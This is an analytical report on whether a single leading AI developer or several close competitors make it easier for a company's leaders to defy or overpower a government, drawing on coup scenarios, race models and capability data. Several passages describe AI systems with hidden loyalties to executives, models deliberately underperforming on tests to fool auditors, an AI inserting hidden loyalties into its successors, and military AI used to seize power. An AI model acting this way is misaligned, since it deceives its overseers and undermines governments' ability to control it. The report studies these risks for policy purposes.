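# Does one leading AI developer, or several close competitors, make it harder to act against a government?

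## The question, the developers and the checks on them

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains AI systems at or near the highest current capability. In late 2026 the leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies. Private firms rarely hold this position in a strategic technology. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Segal points out that public money drove nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. In AI, most of the money is private. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States passed $109 billion in 2024.

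Governments therefore rely on companies for AI they want to use in war, policing and administration. If the leaders of one such company set out to defy or overpower a government, would a long lead over other developers help them, and would close competitors stop them? A lead here means the gap between the best developer and the next, measured in months or in capability. Close competitors are developers similar enough in capability that a customer or a government could replace one with another.

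### Four degrees of action

Unilateral action against a government means that a developer's leaders act without lawful authority or against it. Such action can range from an awkward letter to a coup, so this report divides it into four degrees.

- Refusal. An official asks for something and the company says no. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons is a real example. Refusal sits at the edge of the definition, because a company may be within its rights to turn down a customer.
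- Evasion. The company lets the government believe that it is complying. It might show inspectors a weaker model, for instance, and keep quiet about a stronger one that its own staff already use.
- Pressure. The company makes a government pay for a decision. Segal's example is a firm that cuts a weaker state off from data, computing power or models during a quarrel over taxes or content moderation.
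- Seizure of power. The company takes over the government's own functions. In the plainest version, military AI systems obey the chief executive instead of the chain of command.

The amount of power needed rises steeply down this list. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt a definition from the sociologist Max Weber and define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". A refusal takes little power, mostly a willingness to lose a customer, while a seizure takes enough to beat everyone who would resist. A remedy that works for one item on the list can also fail for the next. A second supplier makes a refusal tolerable, because the government can buy elsewhere, but it does not by itself reveal what the first supplier is hiding.

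### Who can stop a developer

An external check is anyone outside a developer who can detect, refuse, punish or stop what it does. Boards and employees are internal checks. Stead and Hobbs warn that internal checks may weaken, because leaders who once needed the cooperation of senior executives could use loyal AI systems to carry out their will directly. External checks would then matter more.

| External check | What it can do | What it needs in order to work |
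|---|---|---|
| Courts and regulators | Order, fine, license, forbid | Knowledge of what the developer is doing, and someone to enforce the order |
| Procurement | Withhold government contracts or move them | Another supplier good enough to take over |
| Control of chips and power | Starve the developer of computing | Suppliers the developer does not own, and time, since chips already delivered keep running |
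| Police and armed forces | Arrest people, occupy buildings | People who obey the law, with equipment that does not depend on the developer |
| Rival developers | Replace the leader's product, examine its models, help defend against them | Comparable capability, independence and a reason to act |
| Outside evaluators | Test models and report what they find | Access to the strongest models, unreleased ones included, and freedom to publish |

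Segal writes that the leading labs understand their technology better than regulators do, so a sudden jump in capability could catch a government unprepared.

Hardware looks like a much stronger check on developers, because so few companies make or own it. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia made 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A developer that rents its computing capacity can lose access to it. Google is an exception, because it is both a frontier developer and one of the three big owners, and it has its own custom chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of global AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States, so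 the US government can physically reach most of it and other governments mostly cannot.

So far, anyone who wanted to take over a state by force has needed many others to join in or at least stand aside. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could remove this requirement by giving a small group a very large workforce that needs no persuading. It adds that coups almost never happen in mature democracies today, but warns of a future in which armies have handed much of their work to AI systems that somebody else controls.

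### The two arguments

People who fear a large lead start from the idea that only AI will be able to police AI. The researcher Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares this to the police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. As AI gets better at hacking, fraud and propaganda, governments will need AI of similar quality to defend themselves. If one company is far ahead, its rivals will be too weak to help, and governments must buy that defence from the very company they may need defending against. Its systems might be secretly loyal to its executives, and 80,000 Hours notes that outsiders would find this very hard to detect if nobody else had equally sophisticated AI. The company could also keep its best systems to itself, giving a few people exclusive access to their capabilities.

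The opposite worry is that close rivals push each other to go faster and test less, because a developer that spends an extra month on safety testing gives its competitors a month to pass it. This race also affects the government, since an official who wants to restrain one company will be told that another company, or China, will get there first. In a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, fear of China leads Washington to merge all American AI development under one council, which then depends on the systems of a company named Apex AI. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict collapse and China overtaking the United States, and the proposal fails. Segal makes a mild real-life version of this argument, advising that overstepping in the relationship with the labs would slow innovation while the United States is trying to keep its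 lead. On this view, several close competitors are harder to govern than a single leader, and more likely to rush unsafe systems into armies and ministries.

The arguments do not strictly contradict each other, and Cotra accepts both. She would like several companies to be at the same level of capability, but she thinks this conflicts with safety work and that nobody could engineer it precisely. So she looks for measures that would work however large the gap between companies: requiring them to sell any model they use internally, and requiring them to train models to obey the law rather than the company. A third party would have to verify compliance with each, so both measures depend on evaluators having access.

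### Number, lead and control

People easily confuse three facts about the industry: how many developers there are, how far ahead the leading one is, and who runs it.

The number of developers is a poor measure of how far ahead the leader is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a table of model capabilities. The table includes models released in 2026 by at least thirteen organisations, but only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have held the top score since September 2024. A government looking for a replacement supplier would be better off with two equally capable companies than with ten companies if one were two years ahead of the rest.

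Control can change without the lead changing. If a state merges its AI companies into one project, the number of developers in the country falls to one and new people may take charge, but the lead over the nearest foreign developer may not change. A state project also doesn't guarantee that the state is in control. In the 80,000 Hours scenario, Apex comes out of the merger with three of the nine seats on the council, and the council relies on Apex's software for everything it does.

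### How close the developers are in late 2026

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI explains that only the differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, measured by how long they take a person.

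Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it scored 174. Bogaart and colleagues reported that the previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 5-point gap equals a little over four months of progress at that rate.

The four months separate a new record from an older one, though, and the gap between companies did not last. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within days. On 17 November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) already showed the two models roughly tied at the top of the index.

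Five points is also not much larger than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the record holder of June 2026, ran from about 159 to 166. Epoch refits the whole scale as results come in, and Lee's earlier breakdown, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166, three points below its later score. The order of the companies also depended on the subject, with OpenAI's model setting a record in mathematics while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 stayed ahead in programming.

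The developers are also close on other measures, and the lead changes even faster. On 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis' own index with 58 points, eight more than Google's best model (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A day later Google led (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November Anthropic led again, with OpenAI second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). OpenAI came first on a test based on work such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). A government that fell out with any one of the three could switch, with some trouble, to a substitute that is nearly as good for most purposes.

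A government could also fall back on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best of these about six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. Open-weight models matter especially when a company tries to pressure a government, because the company cannot switch off a model that a ministry runs on its own machines.

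All these figures describe models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI scores a model only once it has at least four benchmark results, so systems kept entirely inside a company aren't included. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models without releasing them, and Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in October while only selected users had access to it. The gap between the best unreleased systems might be wider or narrower than the public one, and a developer attempting evasion would want to keep it secret.

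A small gap in months can also be a large gap in capability. Cotra estimates that the top companies have been within a few months of each other over the last couple of years, but expects the same few months to mean far more in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research and progress speeds up sharply. At 14 points a year, a four-month lead is about 5 points. If progress were ten times faster, it would be about 47 points, nearly the whole distance from GPT-4 in March 2023, at 126, to Fable 5.2. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and much of the difference between the two arguments is over whether anything like it will happen.

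### Why states serve as evidence, and where the comparison fails

No AI company has tried to seize a government, and open refusals are rare, so there is little direct evidence of how a lead or a close race affects a developer's behaviour. Historical cases among states are better documented. The United States held a large lead while it alone had the atomic bomb, and it later raced the Soviet Union in missiles when the two were roughly equal in strength. In both cases leaders had to decide what to do with a dangerous technology while watching a rival.

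The comparison has one serious flaw, which is that companies have a government above them and states do not. When a state has a lead, only other states can resist it from outside, so restraining it depends almost entirely on the balance between rivals. A company with the same lead still has to deal with courts, suppliers and police, and its executives live where police can reach them. Two states that promise restraint also need a way to verify that the other side is keeping its word, and can usually answer a breach only by retaliating. Companies can ask a judge to enforce a contract, or a legislature can bind them by law. Evidence from states will therefore tend to exaggerate how much depends on rivals being equal.

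The size of the exaggeration depends on the company and the government. It shrinks if a government comes to rely on one developer for its own defence, because its authority over a company it cannot act without is mostly formal. It is already smaller for weak states dealing with foreign firms. The US government can send marshals to an American data centre, but the small country that Segal imagines losing access to models over a tax dispute can do little more than send a diplomatic note.

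## One company far ahead: the 2025 scenario of AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, sets out the fullest case against a large lead. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might cope with very advanced AI. The paper examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. It therefore concerns seizure of power, the last of the four degrees of action. It considers AI well beyond that of 2025, able to beat the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers.

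"AI-Enabled Coups" argues that advanced AI would raise the risk of a coup in three ways. Leaders could replace staff or soldiers with AI systems that obey them alone. Somebody could build systems with a hidden loyalty, which appear to serve an institution while advancing one person's interests. And a few people could have exclusive access to capabilities that help with seizing power. One company's lead matters most for exclusive access, and it also makes hidden loyalties harder for outsiders to find. It matters little for open obedience, because a president can demand obedient systems from five suppliers as easily as from one.

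### How one developer could end up alone

Forethought expects the number of frontier developers to shrink, partly because of cost. It cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and thinks data centres could cost hundreds of billions. The business also resembles a natural monopoly, like water supply, where one firm can serve everybody more cheaply than two, because developing a model is very expensive but serving one more customer costs very little.

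Automating AI research could also leave one company far ahead. Better AI systems would speed up the development of their successors, so the first company to automate its research might pull away from competitors that had been right behind it. Finally, a government might merge the developers to improve security or pool their chips, and Forethought thinks such a merger could create a lead of many years. A developer far enough ahead could protect its position by buying up chips, lobbying for rules that hold competitors back, or sabotaging them.

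The evidence so far does not much support the cost argument. In April 2025, *AI-Enabled Coups* noted that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. Twenty months later, the same three companies still alternate in first place. High costs may have kept newcomers out, but they haven't pushed out any of the three. The case for one company pulling far ahead therefore rests mostly on automated research and on what governments choose to do.

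### Why the leader would hold back its best systems

A company that sold its best model to everyone would have a technical lead but not exclusive access. Forethought expects the leader to restrict access, often for good reasons. A model that can design weapons or break into well-defended networks is too dangerous to sell to everyone. Companies also use less dangerous capabilities internally for months before releasing them, and that delay would matter far more if research sped up sharply.

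Access could also narrow inside the company. Many employees can now use models with few safety restrictions because their research requires it. If AI systems took over the research, employees would no longer need that access. A chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, citing productivity, and staff would find it hard to refuse. Executives also influence who gets computing capacity, so they could give their own projects more of it.

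Outsiders might not notice any of this. When the paper was written, no rule required developers to disclose what their internal models could do, and a model with a hidden loyalty could deliberately do badly on tests. Close competitors limit the deception somewhat, since an inspector would become suspicious if a company's best model were clearly worse than what its rivals sell. But a company with a secret lead could avoid that suspicion by showing a model about as good as theirs.

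### How a lead weakens outside checks

"AI-Enabled Coups" does not assume that hiding a loyalty is easier than finding one, and it expects methods of detection to improve too. It warns that auditors would be working with weaker AI than the company they were auditing, and perhaps without access to its training data or the internals of its models. If one developer were far enough ahead, it might be the only organisation able to vet its own products. It would probably also be the main supplier of AI to the armed forces, so the government could not easily switch to another. If the company did act against the government, nobody else would have AI good enough to resist.

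Forethought describes four ways of taking power with military AI. What each one requires determines how much it depends on a lead, though Forethought does not rank them this way.

| Route | What happens | How much a lead helps |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Military systems obey one person even when the order is illegal | Little, since the person giving orders needs authority over the systems, not better AI |
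| Hidden loyalty | Military systems secretly answer to someone outside the chain of command | A lot, because auditors with comparable AI might find the loyalty |
| Hacking | An attacker disables some military systems and takes over others | A lot, because the attacker must be far better at hacking than the defenders |
| Secret build-up | A small group uses AI to develop and produce its own weapons | Most of all, and it works even if the army uses no AI |

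Buying from several suppliers gives only limited help with the middle two. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. An army that bought half its drones from each of two companies could still be defeated by one company's drones if the other's didn't intervene.

### Project Prometheus

"AI-Enabled Coups" illustrates this with a short story set in 2030. The US government launches Project Prometheus, which puts frontier AI development and its computing capacity under one authority, and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to lead it. Once the project has an AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He starts to fear that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons. An AI adviser that only he can use proposes making all future systems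 secretly loyal to him.

The systems pass rigorous security tests, and the armed forces put them into drones, tanks and communication networks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

A close rival would have changed the outcome at the security tests. The tests fail because Prometheus is so far ahead of its competitors that no outside organisation can find the hidden loyalty. A second developer with comparable AI could have examined the systems for the Pentagon or supplied alternatives, provided it had real access and was independent of Reeves. It would have had a motive to find faults, though officials might have discounted its findings for that reason. A rival would probably not have helped earlier, when Reeves replaced his staff, and competition might even have made him do so faster.

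The story shows how the steps could fit together, but it doesn't show that they are likely. The government would have to watch one man dismiss the researchers on its most important project without becoming alarmed. Prometheus is also a state project, and the government itself ended the competition, so the story only partly illustrates a private company getting far ahead of its rivals.

### What a four-month lead could be worth

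A company a few months ahead could become much stronger than everyone else if automated research sped up its progress. The three authors estimate about a 40% chance that four months of automated research would bring as much progress as three earlier years, which is nine times the old pace.

Suppose company A automates its research on 1 January and company B, which is four months behind, does so on 1 May. During those four months, B progresses at the ordinary rate and reaches the level A had on 1 January. A meanwhile makes progress that would ordinarily take 36 months, so its lead grows from four months of ordinary progress to three years.

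The same calculation works for other leads and speeds. Each cell shows the gap between the two companies when the second automates its own research, measured by how long that much progress would have taken at the old pace.

| Pace of automated research | One month ahead | Four months ahead | One year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old pace | 2 months | 8 months | 2 years |
| 3 times | 3 months | 1 year | 3 years |
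| 7 times | 7 months | 2 years 4 months | 7 years |
| 9 times | 9 months | 3 years | 9 years |

If both companies then run at nine times the old pace, A's lead stays at three years' worth of progress. The lead grows if research keeps accelerating, and disappears if A runs out of easy discoveries and B catches up. Someone planning a coup may therefore have only a limited time to act, and factories and weapons take a while to build however fast the software improves.

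Davidson revisited the question with Tom Houlden in August 2025. They estimated a chance of about 60% that automated research would compress three years of progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress ten years into less than one. A threefold speed-up would turn a four-month lead into a one-year lead. That would be a serious commercial advantage, but it seems unlikely to be enough to defeat an army.

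### Is research already speeding up?

New evidence came in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, reported the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better.

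METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, then analysed the trend in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), using 13 models that OpenAI had tested on the same sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. This loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step. If the logarithm is natural, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%.

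At 7.1 times the old pace, four months of progress equal 28 at the old pace, not far short of the three years in the coup argument. But the old pace was unusually slow, so the speedup is not good evidence that the intelligence explosion has begun. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress came mostly from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch's capability scale. A 22-point difference on that scale represents over a year and a half of progress.

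According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers wrote on 5 December that OpenAI's loss breaks from its earlier trend, while two general capability measures, including Epoch's, remain on trend. They tentatively suggest that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs.

The cause is also disputed. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks ordinary human work explains most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Fixing the problems also let the company use computing capacity for which it had lacked a good enough method. If gw is right, much of the acceleration came from clearing a backlog and will not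 repeat.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, looks at Epoch's index one company at a time. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited later from the same advance in reinforcement learning.

Two further doubts are weaker. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that the test sample was small. Patel and Han (2026) found in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that from 2019 to 2025 better data made pretraining 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. If that still holds, AI that invents clever designs would speed up the smaller source of progress. But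 AI can also help to select and clean data, and their experiments used small models.

So the observed speed-up is twofold on a broad measure and sevenfold on a narrow one. Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as soon as 2027, with AI contributing, so the factor of nine is not far-fetched. The arithmetic also depends on one company speeding up well before the others. So far the companies have taken turns in the lead, and their best public models were level in November.

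### Cotra's version and her two remedies

Cotra, who also co-wrote METR's analysis of the loss data, published her version of the argument in June 2026. She expects the danger to arise around what she calls AI research parity, roughly the point at which AI systems are as good as people at AI research. She thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead at that point would soon have AI vastly more powerful than its competitors'. The public might then have to "rely entirely on *Claude*" for protection from Claude. If the AI obeyed the chief executive, a government that used it would in effect be staffed by double agents. If the company did not sell the AI to anyone, it might develop weapons that threatened the US military.

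Keeping several companies level would prevent this, but Cotra doubts that anyone could do it precisely. Fast progress would probably make it difficult. At nine times the old pace, as calculated above, two companies within a year's progress of each other would be at most about forty days apart. The biggest training runs take three to four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites. A regulator would therefore have to slow the leader or help the follower before either had finished a run, and it would need to know about models that neither had released.

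Her first remedy is to make companies offer for sale any model they use internally, so that ministries, auditors and rivals could use the same AI as the company's executives. But Forethought expects companies to hold back their most dangerous models for good reason, and a duty to sell would put those models on the market. Forethought instead recommends that developers share capabilities with several independent stakeholders. That would keep hacking tools away from criminals, but somebody would have to choose the stakeholders. Under either remedy, a company with enormous data centres could still run far more copies of a model than its customers could.

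The second remedy is to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them otherwise. The controls matter as much as the training. In one of Forethought's examples, a developer trains an AI to follow any legal instruction, and the AI inserts hidden loyalties into its successors because no law forbids it. The law is also least clear in a constitutional crisis, when obeying it matters most. Two authorities may disagree about what is legal, and the AI would have to decide between them.

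Cotra wants a third party to verify both measures, and a recent attempt shows how hard this is. METR had unusually deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers speed up. Having close competitors was thus a reason for secrecy, which complicates the idea that rivals make a company easier to inspect.

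Competition does not always stop companies from disclosing their progress. Pachocki released OpenAI's loss data even though, as he acknowledged, it showed competitors more clearly where the company stood. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Readers still cannot tell from the two curves which company is ahead, because companies split text into units differently and train on different data.

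### Could a government see it coming and stop it?

The main objection to the argument is that a company, unlike a state, is subject to a government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* compares private companies, state projects and international consortia as developers of human-level AI, and rates a company the least likely to become a de facto world government. The company's government starts with far more force than the company has and can monitor what the company does.

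This objection is strong while the government can still do without the company. After that, its strength depends on how quickly officials notice the danger. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February 2026, and the public found out in late November. Officials may have known earlier, and anyone could test the models that OpenAI released in between. But nine months is more than twice the four months in the coup argument. At nine times the old pace, nine months would bring as much progress as almost seven years did before.

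Officials would also have to understand what they saw. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about how to combine it. If a president wanted to shut down the country's most valuable company on such evidence, many experts would say that nothing unusual was happening.

A lead makes the decision even harder, because if only one company's AI can defend the country's networks, stopping that company would leave them exposed. The objection is therefore most convincing when the company's lead is small or plainly visible, and much less convincing when the lead has grown quickly and in private.

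A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong forum summary of the 2025 report, notes that a coup leader would have to trust the AI to hand over power after seizing it. The leader could not easily have people supervise the AI, since most would oppose the plan. This might deter a cautious executive, though perhaps not a reckless one.

Government intervention may also create a different danger. One reader told Cotra that he thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that it would also concentrate power. Control would then pass from a company executive to a head of government.

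### Estimates from November 2026

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, tried to put numbers on these possibilities. The post, by a pseudonymous author, also appeared in Forethought's newsletter. It gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. That figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Anyone who doubts either assumption should lower it before using it as a forecast.

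Routes that involve only an AI company's leaders account for about 8%. The author keeps this number low mainly because the company's own government could notice the threat and stop it. Heads of government are involved in more than half of the 23%. The most likely routes are for an autocracy to move ahead of the democracies in AI, or for an elected leader to join forces with a leading AI company.

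The numbers have wide ranges, and all of them are either gut estimates or the output of a simple model based on gut estimates. The totals also combine futures with one dominant company and those with several, so they do not show how much of the 8% comes from one company having a lead. They are useful mainly as a ranking: someone who takes the danger seriously still considers a company acting alone the smaller part of it.

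Other researchers rank the dangers differently, and Hadshar says in *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* that they disagree over whether to worry more about the head of a company or a head of state. She co-wrote the 2025 report and wrote the 80,000 Hours analysis of power concentration, and nonplus also publishes through Forethought. Because these works come from a small circle, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be.

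### Why several companies do not remove the risk

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that a single frontier project would make a coup significantly more likely, but that a serious risk would remain with several similarly capable companies, because executives or senior officials could still use their positions to seize power. A head of state could insist that every supplier's military systems put his orders first. An executive could plant a hidden loyalty in a model that customers chose over equally good alternatives. A competent auditor would find the hidden loyalty only if someone hired the auditor and gave them access to the model.

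Forethought's argument also depends partly on competition, which it expects to push AI developers and armed forces to replace people with AI. It also expects military rivalry to lead armed forces to deploy inadequately tested systems. Officials could easily dismiss a warning about coups as speculative if a foreign army were already deploying such systems. A second domestic supplier would make the first easier to replace, but it could add to the pressure to deploy quickly if the contract went to whichever company delivered sooner.

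## Three companies racing: what models and experiments show

The main argument against having several close competitors is that they push each other to move faster at the expense of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the same concern. Researchers call this pressure race dynamics. They have modeled it mathematically since 2013, and in 2026 two researchers reported testing it on people.

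Almost all of this work is about accidents and loss of control, in which an AI system does serious harm that nobody at the company intended, whereas a company that defies a government does so on purpose. Racing could make accidents more likely and still leave companies easier to govern, so evidence that it raises the risk of accidents doesn't necessarily show that it raises the risk of defiance.

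### The original model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later models build on. It was published as an Oxford technical report and, in 2016, as a journal article. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

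A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins without one. The number e, or "enmity", measures how much teams mind losing. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and that the best team is ahead of the second by a gap Δ. The leader can work out how much safety it can afford:

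1. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team must choose safety just below s − Δ, because it starts Δ behind.
2. If the second team overtakes, its chance of success, and so its expected payoff, is almost s − Δ.
3. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the second team values that success at 1 − e. Its expected payoff is (1 − e)s.
4. It therefore stays behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

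The leader chooses as much safety as it can without losing, which is the capability gap (Δ) divided by enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, it would choose safety of 0.5. If two teams are level, the winner takes no precautions, however capable both are.

If every capability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, adding competitors narrows the expected gap between the best two teams. On average, n teams divide that range into n + 1 equal parts, so the expected gap is 1/(n + 1), or 1/3 for two teams and 1/6 for five.

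| Number of teams | Expected gap | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 67% | 42% |
| 5 | 1/6 | 83% | 67% |

In the model, when teams know each other's capabilities, extra teams add danger only by making it more likely that the second-place team is close to the leader. Two evenly matched companies are as dangerous as ten, and a third company that is far behind adds no danger. The model therefore supports the case for a large lead more directly than the case for fewer companies.

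Knowing rivals' capabilities increases the risk of disaster. If no team knows any capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses safety of 1/(en) in the same example. With e at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five, somewhat lower than when every team knows all the capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a strong team feels secure enough to be careful and a larger field is more likely to contain one. With capabilities ranging up to 4 instead of 1, and e at 0.5, the risk is about 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

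A company can do little about its rivals' abilities, but it can change how bad it is to lose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the race model a promise by every firm to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the promise covers half the prize, enmity (e) is 1, and firms consider the donations 40% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity falls to 0.625, and a leader with a gap of 1/3 raises its safety from 33% to 53%. However, the firms have to trust the winner to pay, and the paper acknowledges that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt a court case to enforce the promise.

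### Why companies might race at a loss

*Racing to the Precipice* treats capability as a matter of luck. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead lets firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In this model, if the same resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

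Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a firm that drops out still suffers the catastrophe if another firm causes it, so it might as well try to win. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, they can also lower the risk by leaving room for safety work. Restricting chips could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry.

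*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) takes the same reasoning further. Suppose two companies face the same probability p of a disaster in which each would lose D, and a safe success is worth V to whichever deploys first. A company that deploys first expects (1 − p)V − pD. If it waits and its rival deploys, it expects −pD. Deploying first is therefore better by (1 − p)V, which doesn't depend on D, so even a disaster ten times worse would not give either company a reason to wait.

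That conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that the rival will deploy anyway and that waiting does not make deployment safer. If a year's delay lowered p, or persuaded the rival to wait too, D would matter again. Tan proposes making the company that causes a disaster liable for it, since a penalty that falls on one company does not cancel out. No court could collect after a catastrophe that destroyed the legal system, so the threat of liability would have to deter companies beforehand.

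### How fast would three labs go?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the race quantitatively over what he calls a takeoff period. This period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab divides its computing capacity among serving customers, making its models more capable, and researching safety. A catastrophe at one lab destroys every lab's business.

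| Who sets the pace | Computing devoted to capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

An extra month of delay is useful because safety research continues and makes each later stage less dangerous. If the three labs follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they accept another month of delay when it lowers the accumulated danger by at least 0.25 on Gan's scale. A racing lab accepts it only for a reduction of at least 8.3, which is 33 times as much. Impatience for profits accounts for 0.25 of that 8.3, and another 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger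 it creates. The remaining 7.5 arises because a lab that slows down alone loses ground to the other two.

Adding labs intensifies the competition and increases the share of the danger that labs neglect. The calculation assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, each may move more slowly when there are more labs, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

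The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing into capability research, then worked out how strongly the market would have to reward an early arrival for them to choose that. He set the usefulness of safety research to match the scenario's estimate that strict regulation would cut the risk to 40%. His discount rate and the size of the prize are assumptions too. The model's own result is how much a common rule would change such a race.

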